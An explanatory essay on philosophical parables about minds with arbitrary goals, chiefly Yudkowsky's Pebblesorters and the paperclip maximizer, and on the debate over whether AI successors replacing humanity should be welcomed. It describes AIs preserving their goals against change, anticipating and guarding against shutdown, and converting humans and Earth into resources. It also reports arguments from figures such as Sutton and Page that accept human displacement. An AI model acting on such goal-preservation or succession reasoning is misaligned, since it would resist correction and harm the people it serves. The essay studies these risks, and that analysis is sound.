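# Parables of alien minds with arbitrary goals, and what they show about AI successors

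## The stories and the question they are meant to answer

Since the 2000s, writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence have told stories about minds that want something pointless. In one, a machine turns everything within its reach into paperclips. In another, an alien species devotes its civilization to piling pebbles into heaps of the correct size. These minds are intelligent and bear nobody any malice. Their goals look arbitrary from outside because an onlooker can find no reason to pursue them except that some mind happens to have them.

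The stories are part of a dispute about what should come after humanity. An AI successor is an AI, or a civilization of AIs, that takes over from humans as the main shaper of the future. A few prominent technologists think people should welcome such a successor, and they regard a preference for humans as mere prejudice. Most of the storytellers dislike that prejudice too, but they argue that someone can care about every kind of mind, including machines, and still reject a particular successor because of what it would do with the future.

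### The case for stepping aside

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, states the welcoming view most bluntly. In a talk that Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) dates to 2015, he asked the audience to suppose that everything fails, and the AIs refuse to cooperate, take over and kill everyone. He then asked whether it is "so bad" that humans are not the last form of intelligent life. Humans had succeeded many predecessors, he said, and it was "kind of arrogant" to think that the human form should last forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote the remark in order to answer it in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* The essay is part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where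 they argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

The other standard example is a quarrel between Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), whose sources include two of the guests, places it at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015. Page predicted that humans would merge with intelligent machines, that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, and that the best would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning a person who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) dates the party to 2013 and gives a reason for the insult. Page asked why a machine's consciousness, if it could have one, would not be just as valuable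 as a human's. Musk repeated the story in court in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026), he testified, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist.'" The insult is fairly well attested, but Page's reasoning is less so, because all of these accounts rely on other people's memories of it.

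Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports on a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, who calls people who hold this view "cheerful apocalyptics". Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told Price that they are few but hold very influential positions.

Sutton also probably doesn't believe that just any successor would do. He told Jacobin that the light of humanity, including its consciousness, could go on "without meat humans", which assumes that something conscious does go on. He told Price that human displacement would be acceptable if people really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could". Almost anyone would agree that a universe of paperclips fails that condition. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he allowed that succession could go well or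 badly and said that change ought to be voluntary. In 2026, an interviewer for Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* suggested that success in Sutton's own research might make humans irrelevant, and he answered, "I don't think that's true at all."

Sutton does resist the idea that people should fix the successor's goals. His undated slides for *Creating Human-level AI* describe controlled superintelligent machines as slaves who would become adversaries. The slides recommend that people share power instead, by losing their sense of entitlement and then including AIs in their circle of empathy. Rifat recounts in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton asked at a Toronto conference in 2023 who has the authority to define an AI's goals. Sutton also compared people and AIs with different aims to human beings who live together despite their different aims. The parables bear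 on that comparison because two neighbours who disagree about religion or money still have a great deal in common, while a pebble-sorter might share almost none of it.

Sutton argued to Patel that succession, to AIs or to augmented humans, is inevitable for four reasons: no government or organization gives humanity a single point of view, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things around gain resources and power over time. Patel accepted all four but still objected, using examples from human history. He pointed out that Nazis were human, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to them. A Russian unhappy with the tsar would likewise have been unwise to support change without first asking what kind. Sutton replied that most people have never had much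 influence over such things, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve the way one wants.

Yudkowsky and Soares suspect a simpler mistake. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another part of their supplement, they write that Sutton and Page seem to think greater intelligence leads to greater goodness. This is a guess about what the two men believe, and Sutton's case to Patel did not depend on that belief. A story about a brilliant pebble-sorter is a direct reply to someone who expects wisdom to arrive with intelligence, but it hardly addresses the view that succession will happen whatever anybody prefers.

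### The argument in steps

Cosmopolitanism, in this debate, is the view that minds very unlike ours can matter and that strange civilizations can be worth having. The word goes back to Diogenes the Cynic, who called himself a citizen of the world and not of Sinope, his home city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads this as a denial that he owed Sinope any special service, and says it is much harder to tell what he was in favour of. The charge of "specieism" has the same gap, because a person can deny that being human earns anyone special treatment without saying which futures are good.

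Yudkowsky tried to fill that gap in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines a critic who can easily picture a galactic civilization of agents nothing like humans, each finding great value in its own goals, and who is "not so bigoted" as to mind. Yudkowsky answers that he does not mind either. A galaxy full of beings whose lives he could never understand is what he expects if things go right. His worry is that a future shaped by a mind that did not inherit human values in detail would hold almost nothing of worth, to the critic as much as to himself. Put in steps, the argument runs:

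1. Cosmopolitans value other minds, including very strange ones, and the civilizations such minds might build.
2. Most possible minds do not share that value.
3. A powerful mind without it may use everything within reach for its own goal and leave nothing that cosmopolitans care about.
4. So cosmopolitanism gives no reason to welcome just any successor.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the situation "a cosmic paradox of tolerance" because people who want a diverse and surprising future cannot hand control of it to a mind that would use its head start to make everything the same. They do want humanity to build superintelligence someday, and a future locked into twenty-first-century values strikes them as dystopian. But they recommend backing off for now and learning more first.

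The usual explanation for why a very intelligent mind would not notice that its goal was silly and drop it distinguishes terminal goals, which a mind wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants as means. Intelligence corrects instrumental goals because a smarter planner sees which means fail. It doesn't correct terminal goals in the same way, because the planner judges every plan, including a plan to change its own goals, by the goals it already has. *Value is Fragile* uses boredom as the example. Trying new things is useful to almost any agent, up to a point, because it may turn up a better option. Humans also evolved a desire for novelty for its own sake. A mind that valued exploration only as a means would stop once more searching was no longer worthwhile, and would then repeat the best thing it had found for the rest of its existence.

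A cosmopolitan might also object that the successor is itself one of those other minds, so its own satisfaction should count. It may well count, because nothing in the argument stops a paperclip-making machine from being a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. If it is one, "nothing that cosmopolitans care about" is too strong, and we would have to weigh one ruler's contentment against all the lives it displaced or prevented. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would not necessarily be conscious, and that even a conscious one would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds. Someone who disagrees with them on these points could accept the rest of the argument and be far less alarmed by it.

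### Possible minds and likely minds

The second step, that most possible minds are not cosmopolitan, is easy to confuse with a more modest claim, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence, meaning skill at working out how to get what one wants, can in principle be combined with almost any terminal goal. It implies that a mind could become clever without becoming kind, or even interesting, but it leaves open how often clever minds turn out that way.

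"Most possible minds" means a large proportion of all the minds that could exist in principle, of which evolution and training produce only a small part. Nobody has an agreed way to count these minds, so "most" is less precise than it sounds. Forecasting what minds people will build also requires a premise about how they build them. Printed books are rarely gibberish, even though most possible strings of letters are, because authors do not choose letters at random. Yudkowsky would reply that an author knows how to write a sentence, whereas AI developers do not yet know how to give a machine the values they intend. That may be right, but stories about aliens cannot establish it, because it is a claim about engineering.

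How much of this must be true depends on what the argument is for. A single possible counterexample is enough to refute the rule that cosmopolitans should welcome any successor whatever, and orthogonality supplies one. The second step could read "some possible minds" and the conclusion would still follow. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want to persuade people not to race towards superintelligence, and for that it must be likely that the machines people are actually building would be successors of the bad kind.

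Others dispute that likelihood. Rifat reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who shared the Toronto stage with Sutton, said the historical record holds virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Even if he is right, that record includes no superintelligent machines, so it is weak evidence either way. The third step also requires only that a mind want the resources others live on, even if it does not set out to exterminate anyone.

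### Testing a story by changing it

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" for a thought experiment built to draw out a particular intuitive judgment. He first used it as a complaint but came to think that good intuition pumps are among the most useful tools philosophers have. Some writers on AI apply the term to their own work. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), for example, offers a series of "intuition pumps" to support the view that human values are complex and hard to specify. Dennett, crediting the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, recommends treating an intuition pump as a machine with knobs, changing one feature of the story at a time to see whether it still produces the same judgment. If changing an incidental detail reverses the judgment, the judgment depended on that detail.

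The advice suits these parables because they tend to change everything at once. In a typical telling of the paperclip story, the machine feels nothing, makes one product, kills everybody and rules forever. A listener who recoils learns that something in the story is terrible, but not which thing. In the more careful *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly all of human value except boredom and replays one perfect experience until the end of time. Then he imagines a mind that lacks only the valuing of experience and makes genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He judges both futures close to worthless, but admits he does not know whether the second mind is possible. A strict hedonist would disagree about the first, since repeating the experience does not make it any less perfect.

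Five features are worth watching in every case:

- Whether the mind is conscious. A conscious successor is a plausible moral patient, and Page's reported question about machine consciousness has force only for a successor of that kind.
- Whether its products are varied. Identical paperclips make an easy target. Variety may not be enough either, given that static on a screen never repeats itself and nobody would call it a civilization.
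- Whether it kills to get its way. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that wiping out humanity would be a grotesque tragedy in its own right, whatever came afterwards. Killing can also distort the verdict on everything else, because people who hate what a murderer did are poor judges of the murderer's hobbies. It helps to imagine the same mind arriving in an empty galaxy.
- Whether its control is permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a diverse civilization might one day choose to include minds that care nothing for variety or sentience, with guardrails in place. They object to giving such a mind absolute power. On their view, then, the same goal can be a catastrophe in a ruler and a curiosity in a neighbour.
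- How it came by its goal. A programmer may have typed it in, or natural selection, training or long reflection may have produced it. A blind origin cannot discredit a goal all by itself, since Yudkowsky traces the human love of novelty to evolution and goes on loving novelty. Origin matters more to the forecast: a mind that got its goals from the same sources as people did, or from people, is likelier to share some of theirs.

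## The Pebblesorters: a species that cares only about correct heaps

The Pebblesorters are a species in *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, a short story that Yudkowsky published on 10 August 2008 as part of a long series of blog posts about ethics. Their one passion is sorting pebbles into heaps. They believe that some heaps are correct and others incorrect, and that nothing matters more than building the correct ones and scattering the rest. None of them can explain what makes a heap correct, but their philosophers agree that heaps are the meaning of life and that the only good reason to eat, mate or hold a job is to get more pebbles sorted.

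Yudkowsky leaves the origin of this passion open. It may have come from runaway sexual selection, in which a trait and a mating preference for it strengthen each other over generations, as may have happened with the peacock's tail. Or more powerful minds may have made the Pebblesorters as a work of art and then abandoned them.

Early Pebblesorters built small heaps, of 23 or 29 pebbles, and weren't sure about larger ones. Three thousand years ago a leader named Biko made a heap of 91 and declared it correct, and his followers copied him. Over the next few centuries the best-educated Pebblesorters came to feel that 91 was wrong. Eventually they scattered every heap of that size, with some regret because a few were great works of art. They even scattered Biko's original, which was made of 91 gemstones, no two of the same type or colour.

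Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over whether a heap of 1,957 pebbles was correct. The war ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 pebbles beside a heap of 19. This persuaded the Pebblesorters to stop building heaps of 1,957, at least for the time being.

Yudkowsky never states the rule, but a reader can work it out. A heap is correct when its number of pebbles is prime, meaning greater than 1 and divisible only by 1 and itself. Both 23 and 29 are prime, while 1,957 (19 × 103) and Biko's 91 (7 × 13) are not. One commenter under the original 2008 post of *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* read the whole story without noticing this. Viewers of the 2023 video of the same name could miss it too, because the channel Rational Animations reads the story word for word and adds no explanation.

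The rule also explains why two piles of stones could end a war. Someone looking for the factors of 1,957 by hand would try 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 before reaching 19, but checking the answer only requires multiplying 19 by 103. The Pebblesorters can't describe either procedure, but they have a feel for the result, so they can recognize a good argument. Many human moral arguments seem to work similarly. People hear a comparison, find that they can no longer defend their old belief, and only later try to state the principle behind the change.

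### Why smarter minds need not make smarter heaps

At the end of the story, the Pebblesorters are about to build self-improving AI. Most of them are not worried, because they expect a superintelligence to see immediately which heaps are correct. They say that even if Biko had built an AI and told it to make as many heaps of 91 as possible, it would notice the mistake once it became clever enough and change its goal to something sensible, such as heaps of 101 or 103. They also think that an AI that built heaps of 8 would be too stupid to threaten anyone.

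The Pebblesorters also have evidence for their view that "smarter minds equal smarter heaps." Richer and better-educated civilizations have come to agree about heaps that their ancestors disputed. Their closest animal relatives, the Pebpanzees, make heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally an incorrect 9, while fish make no heaps at all. The Pebblesorters therefore keep combining algorithms at random until something intelligent emerges.

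But all the heap-builders in their evidence already care about heaps. More intelligence leads such creatures to build better heaps because it helps them get what they already want. Humans are an exception to the trend. We are presumably smarter than Pebpanzees and can list correct heap sizes indefinitely, yet, like fish, we build no heaps.

Biko's AI would be another exception. It would rewrite its goal only if doing so led to more heaps of 91, and switching to 101 would lead to fewer. It could know that 91 is 7 times 13 and that every living Pebblesorter would be appalled. Those facts would help it predict who might try to turn it off, but they would not give it a reason to stop.

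The main lesson Yudkowsky wants readers to draw is that a superintelligence could know exactly what humans call good and have no wish to do it, just as it could know exactly which heaps the Pebblesorters call correct and have no wish to build them. The comparison does not prove that goodness and primality are alike, but anyone who expects a smarter mind to be a better one needs to say what is special about goodness, since greater intelligence alone would not make a mind care about correct heaps.

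The Pebblesorters are also much more likeable than most minds in these stories. They have philosophers, works of art and regrets, and they appear to be conscious. A cosmopolitan might well be glad that they exist while thinking their heaps worthless. A long comment under the original post continues the story in a way that challenges this attitude. A brilliant researcher works out the rule behind Pebblesorter judgments and builds an AI that follows it perfectly. The AI then turns everything into correct heaps, including the Pebblesorters. The last survivor watches it begin to convert his body into a heap of 300,007 pebbles.

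The Pebblesorters see nothing wrong with this outcome, because they always said that heaps were the only reason to be alive. But an onlooker who valued the sorters more than the heaps has lost everything worth having, even though the successor inherited its creators' values exactly. Another commenter pointed out that humans, unlike Pebblesorters, value their own species among other things.

### An AI told to make correct heaps

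One objection in the comments is that the Pebblesorters could have asked for what they wanted. A superintelligence would easily see that they were talking about prime numbers, even if they did not. So if they programmed it to make "correct" heaps, it would never build one of 8, 9 or 1,957.

That is true of an AI whose goal already is to make correct heaps in the Pebblesorters' sense. Such an AI will try to find out what "correct" means, and its intelligence will help. But the objection assumes that the AI has this goal, and the Pebblesorters don't know how to give it one. Biko's AI has a different goal, and an AI that emerged from random algorithms could have any goal or none. Either could work out what Pebblesorters mean by "correct" and then ignore it. Another commenter pointed out that the objector also knew 8 was incorrect, and asked whether he now planned to spend his life sorting pebbles.

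Giving a machine the goal is hard when nobody can write down the rule. The Pebblesorters might show it examples instead. If they used only heaps of 2 to 48 pebbles, the machine could learn to build primes, but it could equally learn to accept 2, 3, 5 and any number not divisible by any of those three. The two rules give the same answer for every heap in that range and first differ at 49, which is 7 times 7. The cruder rule also accepts 91 and 1,957, the numbers that gave the Pebblesorters so much trouble. A superintelligence that had acquired the cruder goal would still pursue it even if it later discovered what its makers had meant.

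The objector also claimed more broadly that anyone who programs an AI able to communicate with humans will give it a similar morality without trying. But communication alone doesn't require a shared morality. A human anthropologist could live among the Pebblesorters, speak their language fluently and predict their verdict on any heap without coming to care about heaps. The story provides no evidence about whether the methods that teach a machine to talk also tend to give it the speakers' values. Yudkowsky later took up a similar question in a story about aliens who count the stones in their nests.

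### The Heap Relativists

A few Pebblesorters do worry about AI. The Heap Relativists believe that opinions about heaps have changed at random through history, and that people see progress only because they condemn any past that differs from the present. In their view, 91 simply went out of fashion. Their opponents exclaim "But… 13!", which is a good argument because 13 divides 91. The relativists reply that finding it persuasive is just another convention.

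Some Pebblesorters warn that AIs could form their own culture and decide that heaps of 8 are correct. They say the AIs would be no more right or wrong than Pebblesorters, but Pebblesorter civilization opposes heaps of 8, so nobody should build AI without strapping bombs to the computers. Most Pebblesorters regard this as a philosophy of despair.

Yudkowsky is making fun of the relativists as well as the majority. Some early readers took the relativists to be the heroes, understandably, because they are the only characters who recognize the danger. But they reach their sensible conclusion about AI from a false belief about heaps. Whether 91 is prime does not depend on fashion, and by the standard the Pebblesorters had always applied, scattering those heaps was real progress. The majority correctly believes that there is a fact about which heaps are correct, but wrongly assumes that any sufficiently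 clever mind will act on it.

Yudkowsky's choice of prime numbers matters because whether a number is prime is as objective as anything in mathematics. If he had used an arbitrary list of approved sizes instead, no pair of heaps could have settled the war, and the relativists would have been more or less right. Outsiders don't care whether a heap's size is prime, even though the answer is objective. So a reader can believe wholeheartedly in objective moral truth and still have reason to worry about whether a superintelligence would act on it.

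### What Yudkowsky means by "right"

Yudkowsky had set out his own theory of ethics twelve days earlier, in *The Meaning of Right*. He starts with a child on a railway track and a switch that would stop the train. If we should save the child, we should flip the switch, and if pulling a string flips the switch, we should pull the string. "Should" passes backwards from an outcome to whatever brings it about. We can justify pulling the string by pointing to the switch, the train and finally the child's life. Explanations beyond that point tend to get worse. If someone says that the child might grow up to be a useful trading partner, we can still ask why that matters.

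In Yudkowsky's view, "right" stands for an enormous computation that people perform constantly but could never write down. It takes into account whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. It also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind if they heard them, so people can be wrong, by their own standards, about what is right.

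A property that depends on a computation can still be real. To explain this, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that automatically perceives any group of objects by the remainder when their number is divided by five. Seventeen objects look "2-ish" to it, and it may have no idea why. The objects contain no extra ingredient of 2-ness, but anyone who calls them 3-ish is mistaken. The Pebblesorters are much the same, except that their computation is harder and they have strong feelings about the answer. Yudkowsky published a related post the day before the story appeared. The discussion thread *Seq Rerun Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good* summarizes the post as advice not to look for a pure essence of goodness apart from actual good.

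The computation is also fixed. Yudkowsky writes that if someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing people would not become right. He uses "right" to mean a particular set of questions about survival, happiness and so on, not "whatever I happen to want". Similarly, a drug that made every Pebblesorter love heaps of 8 would not make 8 a prime number.

On this account, a Pebblesorter asks which action leads to prime heaps and a human asks which action is right, so they don't disagree about ethics. Each could answer the other's question accurately without being motivated to act on the answer. Yudkowsky accepts the consequence that no moral argument could persuade every possible mind.

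Yudkowsky uses the same theory to answer an argument by the English philosopher G. E. Moore. Moore held that whatever natural property someone identifies with goodness, we can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. Yudkowsky replies that "right" and a complete description of the computation would refer to the same thing, though nobody could recognize the description as what they mean by "right". A Pebblesorter hearing about prime numbers for the first time might sincerely ask whether prime heaps are always correct. Commenters disagreed about how the Pebblesorters would react. One expected many to feel that life had lost its point, while another expected them to be delighted because they could now calculate the answers and stop fighting.

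The analogy is weaker for disagreements among humans. One commenter objected that all Pebblesorters follow the same rule without knowing it, so better arithmetic would end all their quarrels. Humans may have no such rule in common, even unconsciously. Yudkowsky thinks there is good reason to hope for a lot of overlap, because humans share so much of their psychology. If three people find a pie, they will all think of splitting it into thirds. If one is a psychopath who demands the whole pie, Yudkowsky would say that fairness still means a third each.

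But he admits that two people who knew all the facts and had a million years to think might not agree much more than they do today. In that case they could mean slightly different things by "right", and some of their arguments would resemble the one between the human and the Pebblesorter. This is a serious problem for a theory of ethics, but it matters less in the dispute about successors, because people who disagree about justice or animals can still agree that a universe of pebble heaps would be a poor replacement for everyone they know.

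### Would a general intelligence question its goal?

The Pebblesorters assume that Biko's AI would think about its goal and see that it was wrong. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, offer a more careful version of that thought. They reconstruct the usual case for existential risk, meaning here the risk of human extinction, as follows:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
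2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but they think "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine would need general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, to escape human control. The claim that intelligence can serve any goal holds for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow. Cannon posted the same argument on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts Yudkowsky's posts, under the title *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, and asked readers to point out anything the two of them had missed.

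Müller and Cannon's reasoning depends on what makes a machine dangerous. A chess program that considers only the board threatens nobody. It becomes dangerous only if it can consider the wider world and realize that it could win more games by seizing the electricity supply or killing its opponents. They ask why a machine that can do this would not also question whether winning at chess is worthwhile.

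They imagine an improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but can't think that some things matter more than winning at Go. This limit seems arbitrary to them. Humans can think both thoughts, and a person raised to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, and thinks that it sometimes would. He doubts that it would change them, because it would judge any new goal by the one it already had. A paperclip-making AI that considers preserving ecosystems instead would compare the two options by how many paperclips each leads to, so it would usually keep its original goal.

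Häggström allows exceptions, mostly involving threats and bargains. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy the paperclip maker unless it adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promise to maintain a mountain-sized heap of paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker would agree in order to secure the paperclips.

He also distinguishes two senses in which a thought can be "accessible" to a machine. A superintelligence can consider any thought that a human can, but it won't necessarily believe it. More intelligence can even make belief less likely, as with the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. The Go player can consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means games of Go won, it will correctly judge the claim to be false. If "utility" means the balance of pleasure over suffering, it can accept the claim and ask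 why it should care.

Häggström seems to me too quick to treat all intelligence as instrumental, but his answer to the main argument does not need that claim.

Under the orthogonality thesis, clever minds can think about their goals, but such thinking need not lead them all to the same conclusions. The Pebblesorters have nuclear weapons, a world economy and sceptical philosophers, so they are generally intelligent by any normal standard, and they revise their views about which heaps are worth building. Three thousand years of this have improved their heaps but brought them no closer to human ethics. Müller and Cannon could fairly answer that Yudkowsky invented the Pebblesorters, and that a real species might have lost interest in pebbles long ago.

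Their argument is stronger when a mind has no single clear goal. A person who gives up model railways usually does so because they also care about other things. Häggström suggests that humans change goals so readily because we are confused about what our final goals are, if we have any. A machine with a similar jumble of motives might change a great deal as it reflected, and we could not predict from orthogonality alone where it would end up. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with picturing this reflection as movement through a space of possible goals. A mind's goals might be able to settle almost anywhere in that space, in only one place, or in a limited number of places. If the number is limited, the machine's builders need to start it near a good one.

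Müller and Cannon also consider whether relativism could rescue the case for existential risk. If every goal is as good as every other, reflecting on goals can't reveal a better one. But they say that people who warn about extinction can then only mean that it is bad according to their own ethics, and can't discuss it with somebody who welcomes it. Häggström calls this a straw man, because he is highly sceptical of objective moral truth yet argues about ethics almost every day.

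### The moral realist's reply

A moral realist thinks there are moral truths that don't depend on what anybody wants. Realists can grant everything Yudkowsky says about pebbles and deny that goodness works the same way. On this view, fully understanding that an act is wrong gives anyone a reason not to do it, whatever else they want. An outsider who learns that 103 is prime, which makes it a "correct" heap size for the Pebblesorters, gains no such reason. Outsiders' indifference to heaps therefore isn't evidence of how a superintelligence would respond to goodness.

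Even if this is true, moral realism alone isn't enough to make a machine behave well. Häggström lists three requirements: objective moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and any such agent that learns them must act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three parts. The last is especially demanding because an agent can have a reason to do something and still not do it, as when a smoker has good reason to quit but keeps smoking. Häggström concedes that if all three hold, most of his own argument fails, because he had assumed that a superintelligence could keep a goal like making paperclips, and the Tall Order implies that it couldn't.

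*The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies on moral realism and puts the probability that realism is true at about 85%. A reader who accepts that number and gives each of the other two requirements a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would put the chance of all three at about 42%. That is more reassuring than zero, but too low for most people to rely on for their safety.

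The essay adds a wager that if moral realism is false, then nothing matters, so it would not be bad if everyone died. This is hard to accept. Yudkowsky says he would try to save lives "even if there were no morality", and most people who stopped believing in moral realism would presumably still pull children off railway tracks.

A commenter in *Seq Rerun The Bedrock of Morality*, another LessWrong discussion, offers a less ambitious reply. The commenter argues that human morality approximates objective truths about how agents can achieve well-being and cooperate, much as counting approximates truths about numbers. Pebble-sorting doesn't, so the commenter concludes that it isn't a rival morality. The argument has some merit, because cooperation helps agents with almost any goal, and a Pebblesorter who keeps promises will probably end up with more heaps. But this gives an agent a reason to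 cooperate only while others have something to offer or can fight back. A superintelligence that no longer needed anyone could understand every truth about cooperation and have no use for it. To treat people well, it would still need to care about their well-being, which the argument was supposed to establish.

If the Tall Order holds, people who welcome smarter successors have a much better case, because enough intelligence would bring goodness with it. But humans might not survive the result. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it. Häggström discusses an example from Bostrom in which the true morality requires maximizing pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on it would convert matter into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are very unlikely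 to be that arrangement. In case people still have a say, Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machines could have a hundred billion galaxies and we would keep the Milky Way.

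## The paperclip maximizer: a powerful machine with a trivial goal

The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and is capable enough to turn the Earth into them. Unlike the Pebblesorters, who have philosophers, wars and three thousand years of changing opinions about heaps, it has only its goal. Its story is much better known than theirs, and writers on AI often use its nickname, Clippy, for any powerful mind whose goal looks pointless to humans.

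### Where the story came from

Bostrom (2003) introduces the paperclip example in a single sentence of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, while listing ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies. One difference is that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. One such mind might want only to serve humanity and have no wish to rebel. Another might have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it.

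Later in the paper, Bostrom attributes the goal to a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing the machine's goal system. The machine then turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". Nobody in the paper owns a paperclip company or asks for paperclips. Bostrom still thought superintelligence could reduce other dangers, such as war fought with advanced nanotechnology, and that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built it, with great care, as soon as possible.

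Yudkowsky used the example a few months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Germany in the summer of 2003. On 11 March that year, he told the Extropians, a mailing list for technological optimists, that he feared "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that such a goal seems stupid to us only because of our full moral make-up. Bostrom must have written his paper before the conference, so these dates don't establish who thought of paperclips first. Editors of the Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* entry once credited conversations between the two men, then changed the credit to Yudkowsky's mailing-list message. In 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message of his.

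In February 2004, Keith Henson, another mailing-list member, suggested that the machine might consider what paperclips are for. It might switch from metal to plastic, then to report covers, which do a better job, and finally make magnetic media instead of holding papers together at all. Yudkowsky replied, in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics* (2004), "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Henson was treating paperclips as a means of holding papers together, as humans do. For the machine they are a terminal goal, so it would have no use for a better way to hold papers together.

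### The careless instruction and the squiggle

In the version most people know, someone tells a capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it does exactly that. The computer scientist Venkat Arun describes the story this way in *Let's make paperclips!*, as a thought experiment about a poorly specified AI. The lesson is to be careful about what goal you give an AI.

Yudkowsky has since complained that this was never the lesson. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* renames the machine to prevent the misunderstanding. In the version he says he intended, the builders try to give the AI a more sensible goal, but its internal processes settle on one that looks meaningless from outside. In a 2018 tweet he described a goal that "from our perspective seems randomly-rolled", and that the machine can satisfy most efficiently by making squiggles, tiny molecular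 structures that happen to resemble paperclips. Researchers call the careless instruction an outer alignment failure, because humans gave the machine the wrong goal, and the squiggle an inner alignment failure, because the machine ended up with a different goal from the one they tried to give it.

The surviving texts only partly support Yudkowsky's memory. His 2003 message does not explain how the machine came to have paperclips as its goal. In Bostrom's text, the programmers make a mistake in designing the goal, which sounds more like an outer failure. But neither text contains the popular version, with its factory and obedient machine.

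The two versions may also produce much the same universe, because a factory AI whose goal is only to maximize the number of objects of the right shape would soon be making squiggles. An ordinary paperclip weighs about a gram and is about three centimetres long. Weight falls with the cube of length, so a clip of the same shape but a million times shorter, at 30 nanometres, would weigh 10^18 times less. The same steel would make 10^18 times as many of these clips. They couldn't hold any paper, but they would still count towards the goal.

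The versions differ more in what might prevent the disaster. If the problem is a careless instruction, the obvious remedy is a better one, such as "make ten thousand and then stop". A listener may also decide that the danger is imaginary because no sane company would give a superintelligence such a crude order. In the squiggle version, better wording doesn't help, because the machine never acquires the goal that the words describe. But that version depends on an unargued assumption about what training does to a mind.

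### How the machine chooses

Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines the machine as an agent that takes whichever action it believes will lead to the greatest number of paperclips. More precisely, each clip counts once for every second it exists. If U(w) is the total number of clip-seconds in a possible future w, the machine scores an action a by its expected value:

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w)

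P(w | a) is the probability of future w if the machine takes action a, and the sum covers all the futures the machine considers. The machine takes the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky doesn't require it to consider every possible action, only that when it has evaluated two actions, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

Under this formula, the machine never has enough clips. The trillionth clip counts as much as the first, so the machine would give up a guaranteed trillion clips for a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten quadrillion, which is worth ten trillion on average. It would also seek energy, raw materials, better science and spacecraft, since these would help it make more clips. Like Biko's AI, it would protect its goal.

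To see what this means for people, we can drop the seconds and just count clips. Eight billion people weigh about 4 × 10^11 kilograms, which is enough matter for 4 × 10^14 one-gram clips if we ignore chemistry. Suppose that collecting it uses up energy and materials that could have made 10^14 clips. Converting everyone then yields a net gain of 3 × 10^14 clips over leaving them alone. Because the goal includes only clips, the machine converts everyone, and it would do so even for a net gain of one clip.

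Human bodies are a poor source of steel because each contains only about four grams of iron. The rest of the planet offers far more material. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10^24 kilograms, enough for 6 × 10^27 clips at one gram each. If leaving people alone meant even a one-in-a-billion chance that they would stop the machine from using the planet, the expected loss would be 6 × 10^18 clips, or 15,000 times as many as the entire mass of their bodies could provide. The best-known line about the machine is that it neither hates you nor loves you, and "you are made of atoms it can use for something else", but by this arithmetic it has more reason to guard against what people might do than to want their atoms.

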